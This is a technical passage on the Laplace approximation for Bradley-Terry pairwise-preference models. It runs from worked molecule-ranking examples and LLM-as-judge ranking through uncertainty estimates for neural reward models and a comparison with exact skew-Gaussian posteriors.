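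The precision a pair adds also depends on the size of d, so an even match isn't always the best pair to ask about. With w at 0.897, a pair that differs by one ring (d = 1) adds 0.21 to the precision, one with d = 2.7 adds 0.55, and one with d = 6 adds only 0.16. If d could be fractional, the most informative pair would be one where the model gives the favourite about a 92% chance of winning.

With several features, two molecules can differ greatly and still have the same score. For example, one might be potent but toxic and the other weak but safe. A label for that pair adds a lot of information about how chemists trade potency against safety.

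The curvature of a label's term is the same whichever item wins, so an algorithm can estimate how much a question would narrow the posterior before anyone answers it. But the result depends on the current estimate of p, so it can be badly off when there are few labels.

### Predicting a new choice

In a new pair, one molecule has three more rings than the other, so d = 3. The predicted gap has mean m = 3 × 0.897 = 2.69 and variance v = 3² × 0.327 = 2.94, where 0.327 is 1/H. Plugging the mean gap into the Bradley-Terry model gives σ(2.69) = 0.94.

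The probability of 0.94 is overconfident because it treats the estimate of w as exact. Increasing the gap by one standard deviation raises the probability to 0.99, while decreasing it by the same amount lowers the probability to 0.73. A decrease in the gap changes the probability more than an equal increase does, so the average over the posterior must be below 0.94.

MacKay argued that a classifier should report this average, and proposed a simple approximation to it:

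P(preferred) ≈ σ(m/√(1 + πv/8)).

The derivation starts by replacing σ(z) with the Gaussian curve Φ(z√(π/8)), which has the same slope at zero and stays within 0.02 of it. This curve gives the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z√(π/8). When z is also Gaussian, averaging over it amounts to adding two Gaussian variables, which gives Φ(m√(π/8)/√(1 + πv/8)). Converting back to the logistic curve gives the formula.

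In the example, πv/8 is 1.16, so the formula gives σ(2.69/1.47) = 0.86. Integrating numerically over the same Gaussian gives 0.865, so the formula loses almost no accuracy here. MacKay calls this adjustment "moderation" and reports in his abstract that it improved performance.

Moderation pulls a probability towards 0.5 but never past it, so the model still predicts the same winner. However, it can change which of two predictions is more confident. A pair with a mean gap of 2 and a variance of 0.1 gets a probability of 0.88 after averaging, while the three-ring pair gets 0.86 despite its larger mean gap.

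The probabilities of several choices can't simply be multiplied together, because the choices all depend on the same unknown w. The chance that chemists favour the extra rings in two separate three-ring comparisons is 0.78, whereas squaring the probability for one comparison, 0.865, gives 0.75. The same problem arises on a larger scale in hockey, where a team's chance of reaching a tournament depends on many games. *Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model* (Whelan and Wodon, 2020) suggests drawing many complete sets of team strengths from the Gaussian, calculating the probability of the outcome under each set, and averaging the results.

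### The uncertainty of a score and of a difference

Suppose molecules A and B each have their own score, with independent priors of variance 1, and chemists compare them only with each other. Let each molecule win half the time. The Laplace approximation gives these variances:

| Comparisons | Variance of each score | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.039 |
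| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.0040 |

After 1,000 comparisons, the difference between the scores is almost certain, but the sd of each score is still nearly three-quarters of its prior value. The score of A equals the average of the two scores plus half their difference. The average has a prior variance of 0.5, which comparisons cannot reduce because adding a constant to both scores changes no probability. The variance of each score is therefore 0.5 plus a quarter of the variance of the difference, so it can never fall below 0.5, however many labels are added.

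The part that remains is shared. If A's score is too high by some amount, B's is too high by nearly the same amount, and the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In general,

Var(r(a) − r(b)) = Var(r(a)) + Var(r(b)) − 2 Cov(r(a), r(b)),

and leaving out the covariance can be a costly mistake. Take the original data, with eight wins for A in ten comparisons. The prior variance of the gap is now 2, so the MAP gap is 1.08 instead of 0.897. Each score has an sd of 0.78. Treating the two scores as independent would give the gap an sd of 1.10 and a probability of 84% that A is really the better molecule. The correct sd is 0.65, and the correct probability is 95%.

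This 95% is the probability that A has the higher score. The probability that a chemist picks A next time is only 73%, because the labels are noisy.

The uncertainty of a single score also depends on how the zero point is chosen. After ten evenly split comparisons between molecules A and B, independent priors give each score a variance of 0.58. Fixing A's score at zero, with the same prior on the gap, gives A a variance of 0 and B a variance of 0.33. Making the two scores add up to zero gives each a variance of 0.083. The difference between the scores has a variance of 0.33 in all three cases. A cautious search that ranks molecules by score minus sd would tie A and B under the first and third conventions, but would prefer A under the second only because A's score was fixed at zero.

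*Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) therefore treats two priors as equivalent if they imply the same distribution for the differences between scores. For example, adding the same random constant, with a variance of 100, to every score in the prior would keep the sd of each score always at least 10 without changing any prediction.

This matters most in a search when some items have many labels and others have none. Suppose molecules A and B have been compared with each other thousands of times, while C has no comparisons and an independent prior of variance 1. The sds of the individual scores are 0.71 for A and B and 1 for C, which makes A look almost as uncertain as C. But the sd of the score difference from A is almost zero for B and 1.22 for C. A search that gives a bonus for uncertainty should therefore base it on score differences, or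 part of the bonus will go to molecules whose relative standing is already known.

When comparisons link all N items, the floor under the independent prior is 1/N, so the problem shrinks as the pool grows. It does not shrink if scores are correlated under the prior, as they often are in Gaussian-process priors. If every pair of scores has a prior correlation of 0.5, the variance of each score stays above 0.5 however many items there are.

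*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) uses both kinds of uncertainty to help a user choose a language model. The system repeatedly asks the user which of two models gave the better answer. It combines a Gaussian-process prior with the Laplace approximation, as Chu and Ghahramani did. To predict which model the user will prefer, it uses the variance of the difference, including the covariance. To decide which models to try next, it adds a multiple of the sd of a single model's score.

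The method still settled on a suitable model every time in tests with 25 models and 20 simulated users. Nguyen and colleagues also ran versions without language feedback or without a penalty for cost, but these kept the single-score bonus, so we can't tell from the results whether the method would have needed fewer questions with a bonus based on differences.

Two simple methods avoid the problem. One is to choose a reference, such as the best molecule so far, and calculate the variance of the difference between each candidate's score and the reference's. For a linear score this variance is dᵀH⁻¹d, where d is the candidate's features minus those of the reference. The other is to draw a complete set of weights from the posterior and rank all candidates under that draw, so that any shared error shifts their scores equally. If each candidate's score were drawn separately, the shared error would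 shift the scores by different amounts.

If chemists compare molecules only within two projects of five molecules each, the difference in score between a molecule in one project and a molecule in the other keeps a variance of at least 0.4, however many of these comparisons they make. This uncertainty is real, not an artefact of the scores' arbitrary zero, and a few comparisons across the projects would reduce it.

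### One score per item

When every item has its own score, the feature difference for a comparison between items j and k has a 1 for the winner, a −1 for the loser and zeros elsewhere. The Hessian then has a simple form. Let n_jk be the number of comparisons between j and k, and let p_jk = σ(r(j) − r(k)) at the MAP estimate. The entries are

H_jk = −n_jk p_jk(1 − p_jk) when j and k differ, and

H_jj = λ + Σ_k n_jk p_jk(1 − p_jk).

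*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) derives the same entries except for λ. Whelan and Wodon's printed formula omits n_jk from the diagonal sum, which must be a slip, because without a prior each row should add up to zero. If C = H⁻¹, the variance of the difference between j and k is C_jj + C_kk − 2C_jk.

Engineers use matrices of this form to analyze electrical circuits. Each compared pair acts like a wire with conductance n_jk p_jk(1 − p_jk), and without a prior, the variance of the score difference between two items is the electrical resistance between them. In the earlier example, A beat B eight times in ten and B beat C seven times in ten, so the variances are 1/(10 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.625 and 1/(10 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.476. Nobody has compared A and C, but resistances in a chain add up, so their score difference of 2.23 has a variance of 0.625 + 0.476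 = 1.10 and an sd of 1.05. The model predicted that A would beat C 90% of the time, with a 95% range of 54% to 99%. Averaging over the posterior gives 87%.

A direct comparison acts like a second wire between A and C. Ten of them would roughly halve the variance, to 0.56.

If λ is zero, H has no inverse, because E does not change in the direction that raises all scores by the same amount. Whelan and Wodon encounter this problem when rating 60 college hockey teams that play roughly 30 to 40 games each. They use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix in the other 59 directions and amounts to making the scores sum to zero. Another option is to put a prior on only one item's score, as Liusie and colleagues do in a related model with Gaussian noise.

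Their formula for that model shows that a single score's variance can be misleading. If a judge compares each of 16 texts once with every other, and the prior on the chosen text has the same variance as one comparison, that text's score has a variance of 1 and the other scores have a variance of 1.125. The difference between any two scores has a variance of only 0.125.

A prior on every score avoids the need for such devices. Whelan set out four requirements for the prior in a fair rating system: it should treat all teams alike, treat winning and losing symmetrically, be a proper probability distribution, and imply the same beliefs about the remaining teams if one drops out. A flat prior fails because it does not integrate to 1. Independent Gaussian priors on the scores meet all four requirements, but the requirements don't determine how wide the Gaussians should be.

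### Ranking texts with a language model as judge

People who need to rank many texts now often ask a language model to compare them in pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, and each comparison takes computing time, so it helps to fit scores to a fraction of the pairs. A language model can also output a probability, such as 0.8 that text A is better than text B. Liusie and colleagues use this probability as a fractional label, so the log-likelihood is 0.8 log σ(g) + 0.2 log σ(−g), where g is A's score minus B's.

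Without a prior, this single label of 0.8 gives a gap of log 4, the same as eight wins in ten. The curvature is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, a tenth of the curvature from ten labels, so the standard deviation is 2.5 instead of 0.79. The Laplace approximation therefore counts a fractional label as one comparison, however confident the language model is.

The main test used SummEval, a collection of 100 news articles with 16 summaries each, which people had rated on four qualities. Each article has 240 possible comparisons, counting both orders of each pair. Liusie and colleagues selected 48 at random and measured the rank correlation between the resulting ranking and the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. With the 3-billion-parameter model Flan-T5 as judge, counting wins gave 0.34, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model gave 0.37, and the version with fractional labels gave 0.43. With all 240 comparisons,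 the methods gave about 0.44.

The extra information in the probabilities therefore made up for most of the missing comparisons. On larger collections of stories and exam questions, making ten times as many comparisons raised the correlation by only 0.008 on average.

As the comparisons accumulate, the variance of every difference falls, but the correlation with human ratings levels off at 0.44. The sd measures uncertainty about which text the language model prefers. It does not include the chance that people disagree with the model, and collecting more comparisons from the same model will not reduce that chance.

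The order of the texts can also affect the answers. Llama2-7B gave the text in one position an average probability of 0.78 over many pairs, where an unbiased judge would average 0.5. One can ask about each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of queries, or fit an extra parameter for the position advantage, as is done for home advantage in sports.

Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, use the Laplace approximation to choose which pairs the judge compares. They place a standard normal prior on each score, compute H⁻¹, choose a pair, obtain the judge's answer and update. An earlier rule selects the pair with the largest p(1 − p) times the variance of the score difference, which reduces the overall uncertainty most. Their own rule selects the pair most likely to be in the wrong order,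 which has probability Φ(−|gap|/sd), where sd is the standard deviation of the score difference. This favours pairs whose gap is small compared with its uncertainty.

They counted how many answers each rule needed to reach 90% of the correlation they got from all 240. For ranking summaries by coherence with Flan-T5, the earlier rule needed about 83 and the new one about 28. Across their tests, the new rule needed roughly half as many answers. This makes sense because the aim was a correct ranking, and the exact size of a large gap doesn't affect the ranking.

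With 1,056 stories, updating after every answer was too slow, so Fathullah and Gales chose questions in batches of 100 or 400. The earlier rule did worse than random selection because it filled each batch with similar pairs. Batching harmed the rule based on wrong orders much less.

Their attempt to identify unreliable rankings was less successful. They measured the overall spread of the Gaussian for each article and tested whether it could separate rankings with above-median accuracy from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a Bradley-Terry model with Flan-T5 reached 0.64. A linear Gaussian model produced equally accurate rankings but reached only 0.55, so accurate rankings do not guarantee good uncertainty estimates. The measure does not account for gaps between scores, but a ranking with large gaps can be reliable even when the spread is wide.

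In many of the tests, the rankings became less accurate as the last comparisons were added. Fathullah and Gales attribute this to overconfident probabilities from the language models. They also warn that the true posterior may be skewed or have several peaks. With a Gaussian prior and Bradley-Terry labels, E is convex, so the posterior has only one peak, but it can still be skewed.

Language models that judge the same texts may not be equally reliable. *Who can we trust?* (2026) adds a reliability parameter for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model and estimates it together with the scores, without any human labels. If reliability multiplies the score gap by a factor s, so that p = σ(s(r(a) − r(b))), each label adds s²p(1 − p) to the curvature used in the Laplace approximation. Near an even match, each label from a judge with half the reliability therefore contributes a quarter as much information.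 However, the model estimates reliability only from how well the judges' answers fit one shared set of scores, so it would rate judges that all prefer longer texts as reliable.

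## Extending the approximation to neural reward models

For a linear score, the method is to find the minimum of E, compute the Hessian there and invert it. This method fails for most reward models today, which are neural networks, often a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number. One obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every parameter. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, adapted a language model with 7 billion parameters by training only about 6 million extra ones. Even for these extra parameters alone, the Hessian would have 36 trillion entries and fill about 144 terabytes. Inverting it would be harder still, because the work grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

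### A network with two weights

A tiny network shows what else goes wrong. Let the score be w₁w₂ times the number of rings, which amounts to two layers with one weight each. As before, chemists compare molecules that differ by one ring and choose the one with more rings eight times in ten. With λ = 1,

E = 8 log(1 + e^(−w₁w₂)) + 2 log(1 + e^(w₁w₂)) + (w₁² + w₂²)/2 + constant.

E has two minima, one where both weights are 0.92 and one where both are −0.92. A Gaussian centred on one of them leaves out the other. This doesn't affect the result here, because both minima give a score gap of 0.85. In a large network, however, two minima can fit the labels equally well but give different predictions for new molecules.

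Halfway between the minima, where both weights are zero, the slope is also zero. The curvature there is 4 in one direction and −2 in another, and a negative curvature would imply a negative variance. Engineers rarely train a real network to an exact minimum, so its Hessian can also have directions of negative curvature.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix

Let J(x) be the gradient of the score r(x) with respect to the parameters, written as a row. For label i, let j_i be the winner's gradient minus the loser's, written as a column. Differentiating E twice gives

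∇²E = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) j_i j_iᵀ − Σ (1 − p_i) ∇²(r(winner) − r(loser)) + λI.

The first sum has the same form as for a linear score, with gradients in place of features. The second sum contains the curvature of the network itself and can have either sign. The generalised Gauss-Newton approximation drops it:

H ≈ Σ p_i(1 − p_i) j_i j_iᵀ + λI.

This matrix has positive curvature in every direction, and it needs only first derivatives, which standard software computes quickly. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, discuss two conditions that would make the dropped term zero. Either the network predicts every label perfectly or its output is linear in its parameters. Noisy preference labels rule out the first condition. Immer and colleagues therefore treat the approximation as a change of model, which replaces the network near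 θ̂ with

r(x; θ) ≈ r(x; θ̂) + J(x)(θ − θ̂).

This is linear in θ, though still not in x. The variance of one score is then J(x)H⁻¹J(x)ᵀ, and for the difference between items a and b it is

Var(r(a) − r(b)) = (J(a) − J(b)) H⁻¹ (J(a) − J(b))ᵀ.

Subtracting the gradients first takes care of the covariance. The extra cost is one backward pass through the network per item.

It may seem more faithful to draw weights from the Gaussian and run the original network with them. For the two-weight network, this works badly:

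| Calculation | Mean gap | sd of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, by numerical integration | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Linearised, true Hessian | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Linearised, Gauss-Newton | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Original network, weights drawn from the Gauss-Newton Gaussian | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Linearised, ignoring the covariance between w₁ and w₂ | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Linearised, only w₂ uncertain | 0.85 | 0.55 |

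The labels constrain the product w₁w₂ fairly well but constrain each weight alone only weakly. The Gaussian is therefore wide in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other. The weight pairs that fit the labels lie along a curve, but the Gaussian extends along a straight line, so many draws from it have a product that is far too small.

Immer and colleagues found the same problem in a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The trained network's accuracy was 80.9%. Averaging predictions over weights drawn from the Gaussian reduced accuracy to 21.7%, whereas the linearised network with the same Gaussian reached 81.4%.

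### When there are fewer labels than parameters

Linearising does not make H any smaller. But with N labels, the same variance can come from an N × N matrix. Let K have entries j_i·j_k/λ, let W be the diagonal matrix of the p_i(1 − p_i), and let j be the gradient difference for a new pair. Then

v = j·j/λ − kᵀ(K + W⁻¹)⁻¹k,

where k has entries j·j_i/λ. The first term is the variance before any labels, and the second is the reduction due to the labels. This is a Gaussian-process calculation, and it gives exactly the same answer as inverting the Gauss-Newton matrix.

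For 5,000 labels, K has 25 million entries, which fit easily in memory. But with 6 million parameters, storing one gradient difference per label takes about 120 gigabytes, and recomputing these differences for each new pair is slow. Immer and colleagues used a random subset of the data instead. A subset of just 50 examples gave better results than the plain network, though more examples always helped. Leaving out labels makes the variance too large in the directions those labels would have narrowed.

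### Kronecker factors

Another approach keeps all the labels and simplifies H. The crudest version keeps only the diagonal, which stores one number per parameter but ignores all covariances between parameters. Daxberger and colleagues found that the diagonal version performed significantly worse than versions that keep some of the off-diagonal structure, and Yang and colleagues found that it did not consistently improve calibration.

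The usual compromise is Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC). Within one layer, each entry of the gradient is the product of an input to the layer and the gradient at one of its outputs. The layer's block of H is therefore a sum of Kronecker products, each a large matrix made of scaled copies of a smaller one. KFAC replaces this sum with a single Kronecker product of two averages, one over inputs and one over output gradients. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two factors together have 34 million. Inverting the approximate block only requires inverting each factor separately.

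KFAC ignores covariances between layers and assumes that the size of the inputs is unrelated to the size of the gradients. In the two-weight network each layer has one weight, so KFAC gives the same result as the row of the table that ignores covariance, an sd of 0.78 instead of 0.61.

Unlike in ordinary classification, the gradient for a preference label is a difference between the gradients of two items' scores, so squaring it produces cross terms. Software that treats the winner and the loser as separate examples drops those terms. It then counts each comparison as evidence about a constant added to every score, although comparisons carry no information about such a constant. A useful check is that adding this constant to the network does not change the variance of any score difference.

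### Last-layer Laplace

A simpler option is to treat only the final layer as uncertain. If φ(x) is the vector that enters this layer, the score is θ·φ(x), and the method from the previous section applies without change. The Gauss-Newton matrix equals the true Hessian, and linearising the score introduces no error. The variance of a score difference is again dᵀH⁻¹d, with d = φ(a) − φ(b).

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the Laplace approximation to a Bradley-Terry reward model whose final part has about 512 parameters, on top of a frozen language model. A 512-by-512 matrix takes up about a megabyte. Scoring a new item needs only a forward pass, which matters when a search has millions of candidates.

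Last-layer Laplace treats the learned features as certain. Suppose the earlier layers encode the number of rings in a molecule but not its toxicity. A poisonous molecule with a familiar number of rings then has familiar features, and its sd will be small even though nobody has judged anything like it. With the same λ and the Gauss-Newton matrix, the last-layer variance cannot exceed the variance from all the weights, because fixing some weights only removes uncertainty. In the table, the sd is 0.55 with last-layer Laplace and 0.61 with all the weights.

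Even so, Daxberger and colleagues recommend applying the approximation to only the last layer by default when a network is already trained. In their tests on image classifiers, this usually did better than applying it to all the weights, which tended to make the predictions underconfident.

### Laplace over adapter weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) retrains a language model by training relatively few new weights. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and adds a product BA of two thin matrices. With rank 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 65,536 new weights instead of 16.8 million. Yang and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to these adapter weights throughout the network, which accounts for some uncertainty in the features but still treats W₀ as certain. Centring the prior on zero assumes that the original language model needs only small changes.

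The two-weight network is a miniature adapter, with w₁ as A and w₂ as B. It shows why Yang and colleagues predict with the linearised model and what they lose by treating A and B as separate layers. KFAC alone is not enough, because one of the two factors for each thin matrix is still 4,096 by 4,096. Yang and colleagues approximate this large factor with a low-rank matrix, such as one of rank 10, built up one training example at a time. The largest matrix to invert then has as many rows as the adapter's rank times the approximation's rank, or 80 for ranks 8 and 10. Directions outside the low-rank approximation keep their prior variance, as if the labels carried no information about them.

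Fitting this approximation added only 1% to 5% to the memory needed for training. Prediction adds more overhead because each new item needs a backward pass, as *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured memory during prediction and found that Laplace needed far more than the other methods as the language model grew.

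Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, use the method on a Bradley-Terry reward model, with results that a later section covers. Equation 13 of that paper has a sign slip. It gives the covariance as −(∇² log P + λI)⁻¹, where P is the likelihood. The correct form is

Σ = (−∇² log P + λI)⁻¹, evaluated at θ̂.

The printed formula subtracts the prior precision instead of adding it. In the one-weight example from the previous section, the correct variance is 1/(2.06 + 1) = 0.33, but the printed formula gives 1/(2.06 − 1) = 0.94. In a direction without labels, it gives a negative variance, −1/λ. Equation 8 of the 2023 paper has the same error, but the paper's algorithms add λ correctly, so the error is probably only in print. In those algorithms, the sum of the curvature and λI is labelled the covariance, but it is the precision and still needs to be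 inverted to give the covariance.

The 2024 paper also computes the variance of each answer's own score. To compare two answers to the same prompt, one should subtract their gradients before computing the variance, as above.

### Setting the prior precision

λ often matters more than the choice between these approximations. Suppose the labels contribute a precision of 100 in one direction and nothing in another. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.01 barely changes the sd in the first direction, which stays at about 0.1. In the second it raises the sd from 1 to 10. A last layer with 2,048 features and 1,000 labels has at least 1,048 directions of the second kind. The uncertainty of unfamiliar items, which a search needs most, therefore comes largely from λ.

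The previous section chose λ by the probability it gives to the observed labels, known as the marginal likelihood or evidence. For a network, with G for the sum Σ p_i(1 − p_i) j_i j_iᵀ, its logarithm is approximately

−Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))) − (λ/2)|θ̂|² − ½ log det(I + G/λ).

The second term favours a small λ if the fitted weights are large, and the third penalises a prior much wider than the posterior. The formula needs no held-out labels, but it assumes that θ̂ is a minimum. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz et al., 2022) shows that the formula can fail badly when training stops early. In one small example, the resulting error bars were wider than the spread of the data. The paper's remedy is to keep the gradients fixed, minimise the linearised model's loss, which is a convex problem, and use the resulting weights in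 the formula.

They also found a problem with normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network. Doubling the weights before such a layer leaves the output unchanged, but the λ term always favours smaller weights, so E has no minimum. With a single λ, the error bars depend on the arbitrary size of those weights. Giving each layer its own λ solves this.

The alternative is to choose the λ that best predicts held-out labels, using probabilities averaged over the posterior. Results from Yang and colleagues' 2023 paper suggest that how λ is chosen can matter a lot. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on six question-answering tasks. Without Laplace, it was 18 to 20 percentage points. Applying Laplace to only the output layer's adapter weights reduced it to 15.8 points when they set λ by the evidence, and to 5.4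 when they used held-out data. The two tests used different stages of training, so λ may not explain the whole difference.

With held-out data, Laplace over all the adapters did only slightly better, at 4.8. Temperature scaling, which divides every output by one constant, reached 6.4, and Samplawski and colleagues also found it competitive. Since a single constant achieves most of the calibration, good calibration on held-out labels does not prove that the model identifies which items are more uncertain. Held-out labels also resemble the training labels, whereas a search may reach items far from both.

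### The procedure

The following version uses the last layer and held-out labels.

1. Set aside about a fifth of the labels. Keep all pairs from the same prompt or ranking on the same side of the split.
2. Train the network on the other labels by minimising Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))) plus weight decay. If the software averages the loss over N labels instead of adding it up, a prior precision of λ corresponds to weight decay of λ/N.
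3. Freeze the earlier layers, switch off dropout, and compute φ(x) for every item. Rescale each feature to a similar spread, so that one λ suits them all.
4. For each training label, compute d_i, the winner's features minus the loser's.
5. Choose a grid of values for λ, such as powers of 10 from 0.001 to 1,000. For each value, refit the last layer by Newton's method until the slope of E is zero. Then compute p_i = σ(θ̂·d_i) and H = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ + λI.
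6. For each held-out label, compute m = θ̂·d and v = dᵀH⁻¹d, where d is again winner minus loser. The predicted probability of the label is σ(m/√(1 + πv/8)). Keep the λ with the highest sum of log probabilities.
7. Factor the chosen H as LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular (the Cholesky decomposition). This avoids computing H⁻¹ directly.
8. To compare a candidate with a reference item, let d be the candidate's features minus the reference's. Solve Lu = d. The score difference is θ̂·d and its sd is |u|.
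9. To draw a complete scoring function, draw a list z of independent standard normal numbers, solve Lᵀt = z, and score every candidate with θ̂ + t.

With K features, storing H takes K² numbers, building it takes about NK² operations, and factoring it takes about K³. For adapters, J(x)ᵀ replaces φ(x), the Kronecker approximation of H replaces H, and the linearised score applies throughout. If the λ in step 6 is at either end of the grid, the grid needs extending. Repeating the search with λ ten times larger and ten times smaller is also worthwhile, to see whether it still picks the same items.

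### Other ways to estimate the uncertainty

An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and measures how much the score differences vary across them. This takes several times as much compute, but Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, conclude that only methods that train several full networks explore different minima, and that these methods give the strongest uncertainty estimates.

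Variational methods learn the centre and width of a Gaussian during training, while Laplace computes the width from the curvature afterwards. Samplawski and colleagues found variational methods more promising than Laplace for adapters. When they used each method to select its training examples, ten at a time, Laplace predicted worse than the other Bayesian methods, possibly because so few examples gave a poor estimate of the Hessian. Those tests used multiple-choice questions rather than preferences. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) updates a Gaussian over a small subspace of the network's weights using preference data, and its method matches or beats four common Bayesian methods on simulated control tasks.

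A network can also output its own uncertainty, for example as a mean and a variance. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a reward model that reads a few example preferences and gives each answer a score and a confidence. This takes a single forward pass, but the confidence is a learned guess. They prove that, for any one pair, the confidence that minimizes the training loss depends only on the prior and the number of examples shown, so the loss does not push the model to lower its confidence for an unfamiliar answer.

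## How close the Gaussian comes to the exact posterior

Every version of the Laplace approximation produces a Gaussian, but the posterior after pairwise labels is never exactly Gaussian. In small problems, researchers can compute the true posterior and measure the approximation's error and its effect on a search.

### Each label cuts off one side

Suppose the prior on the score gap between molecules A and B (A minus B) is a bell curve centred on zero, and a chemist picks A. If chemists never made mistakes, this answer would rule out every negative gap and leave only the right half of the curve. Because they do make mistakes, the prior density at each gap is instead multiplied by the probability that a chemist would pick A. That probability rises gradually from near 0 for very negative gaps to near 1 for very positive ones, so the left side of the curve shrinks and the right side hardly changes.

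Skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by sd³, measures this lopsidedness. It is zero for any symmetric distribution and about 1 for half a bell curve. With Gaussian label noise, one label gives the gap's posterior a skewness of 0.14 if the prior is as wide as the noise, and 0.96 if the prior is ten times as wide.

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2021), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, worked out the whole posterior for the model of Chu and Ghahramani, which combines a Gaussian-process prior with Gaussian label noise (probit labels). If the noise in a difference has an sd of 1, the posterior density of the scores is proportional to

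(Gaussian prior density) × Π Φ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

with one factor Φ for each label. They prove that this is a skew Gaussian process, a known family that includes the ordinary Gaussian process as a special case. A draw from it is a Gaussian draw plus a weighted sum of other Gaussian variables, one per label, each cut off at a threshold. The computer can draw the cut-off variables once and reuse them for every candidate, which makes the exact posterior practical for a search.

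A one-dimensional example uses the function cos(5x) + e^(−x²/2), which peaks at x = 0. The data are only seven comparisons between random points, all correct. The Laplace approximation and the exact posterior are based on the same prior. At x = 0.19, near the peak, the Laplace approximation gives a mean score that is much too low and misses much of the range that the exact posterior covers.

Benavoli and colleagues then used a search to choose four more comparisons. At each step, it picked the point whose score difference from the best point so far had the highest upper end of its 95% interval. The first choice was the same with both posteriors. With the Laplace posterior, the later choices were at the edge of the search range, while the second choice with the exact posterior was very close to the peak. The skewness of the score difference reached −1.3 during the run. It is negative because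 the best point so far had won its comparisons, which cuts off the positive side.

The prior variance printed for this example, 0.02, is probably a slip. If scores varied so little, each answer would be nearly random and the skewness could hardly exceed 0.01. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) uses a variance of 50, which is 1/0.02, in a similar example with the same function. With that variance, the gap between two distant points has a prior sd of 10, ten times the label noise. A prior this wide makes the effect of each cut as large as it can be.

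### What the error costs a search

The fairest test in the 2021 paper repeats the one-dimensional search 20 times, each time starting from ten random comparisons. Both methods use the same prior settings, so only the calculation of the posterior differs. The exact posterior did better under every acquisition function (the rule that ranks candidates for the next trial). The gap was smaller under Thompson sampling, which draws one function from the posterior and picks the best point under that draw. Random draws already explore a good deal, so the exact shape of the posterior presumably matters less.

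Benavoli and colleagues also tested both methods on six standard functions with one to six inputs, using 20 repeats and 100 comparisons per run. Search with the exact posterior beat search with Laplace on all six, under every acquisition function, and took less computing time. Here the prior settings were tuned separately for each method, which may explain some of the advantage. But both methods calculated the uncertainty of the difference from the best point so far, so the earlier problem with the uncertainty of single scores cannot explain the result.

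Another experiment in the 2020 paper suggests one way Laplace can fail. Benavoli and colleagues used each method to choose training examples for a yes-or-no classifier, starting from 10 labels and adding 90, on eight public datasets. With Laplace, accuracy often did not improve at all. The method kept selecting examples that were already labelled, so the final training set contained many repeats. The exact posterior produced the most varied selection on every dataset and the highest accuracy.

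The results are clear, but the setting favours the exact posterior because labels were few and, in the one-dimensional example, contained no errors. A chemist who sometimes changes their mind gives answers that constrain the posterior less sharply.

### How quickly the skewness fades

The Laplace approximation drops the third-order term of the log posterior, and putting it back shows how large the error is. Let l be the log posterior and l‴ its third derivative at the peak ŵ. Write w = ŵ + sd·z, where sd comes from the Laplace approximation, and let a = l‴·sd³. For small a, the density of z is approximately proportional to

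e^(−z²/2)(1 + az³/6).

For a standard normal variable, z⁴ averages 3 and z⁶ averages 15. The mean of z is therefore 3a/6 = a/2, and the average of z³ is 15a/6 = 5a/2. The third moment about the mean is 5a/2 − 3(a/2) = a. To first order the variance does not change, so

skewness ≈ l‴·sd³,

and the true mean lies about half that many sds from the peak.

In the example with one weight and ten labels, l‴ = 10p(1 − p)(2p − 1). For eight wins, p is 0.710 and l‴ is 0.865. Multiplying by 0.57³ gives a skewness of about 0.16. For ten wins out of ten, the result is 0.25. Numerical integration of the exact posterior shows how well this works:

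| Wins and prior sd | Mean: Laplace, exact | sd: Laplace, exact | Skewness: formula, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10, prior sd 1 | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.57, 0.59 | 0.16, 0.15 |
| 10 of 10, prior sd 1 | 1.63, 1.71 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.25, 0.23 |
| 10 of 10, prior sd 10 | 5.25, 9.76 | 4.0, 5.6 | 3.3, 1.0 |

With a prior sd of 1, the Laplace approximation is good enough for most purposes. After eight wins in ten comparisons, the exact posterior probability that chemists like extra rings is 95%, and Laplace gives 94%.

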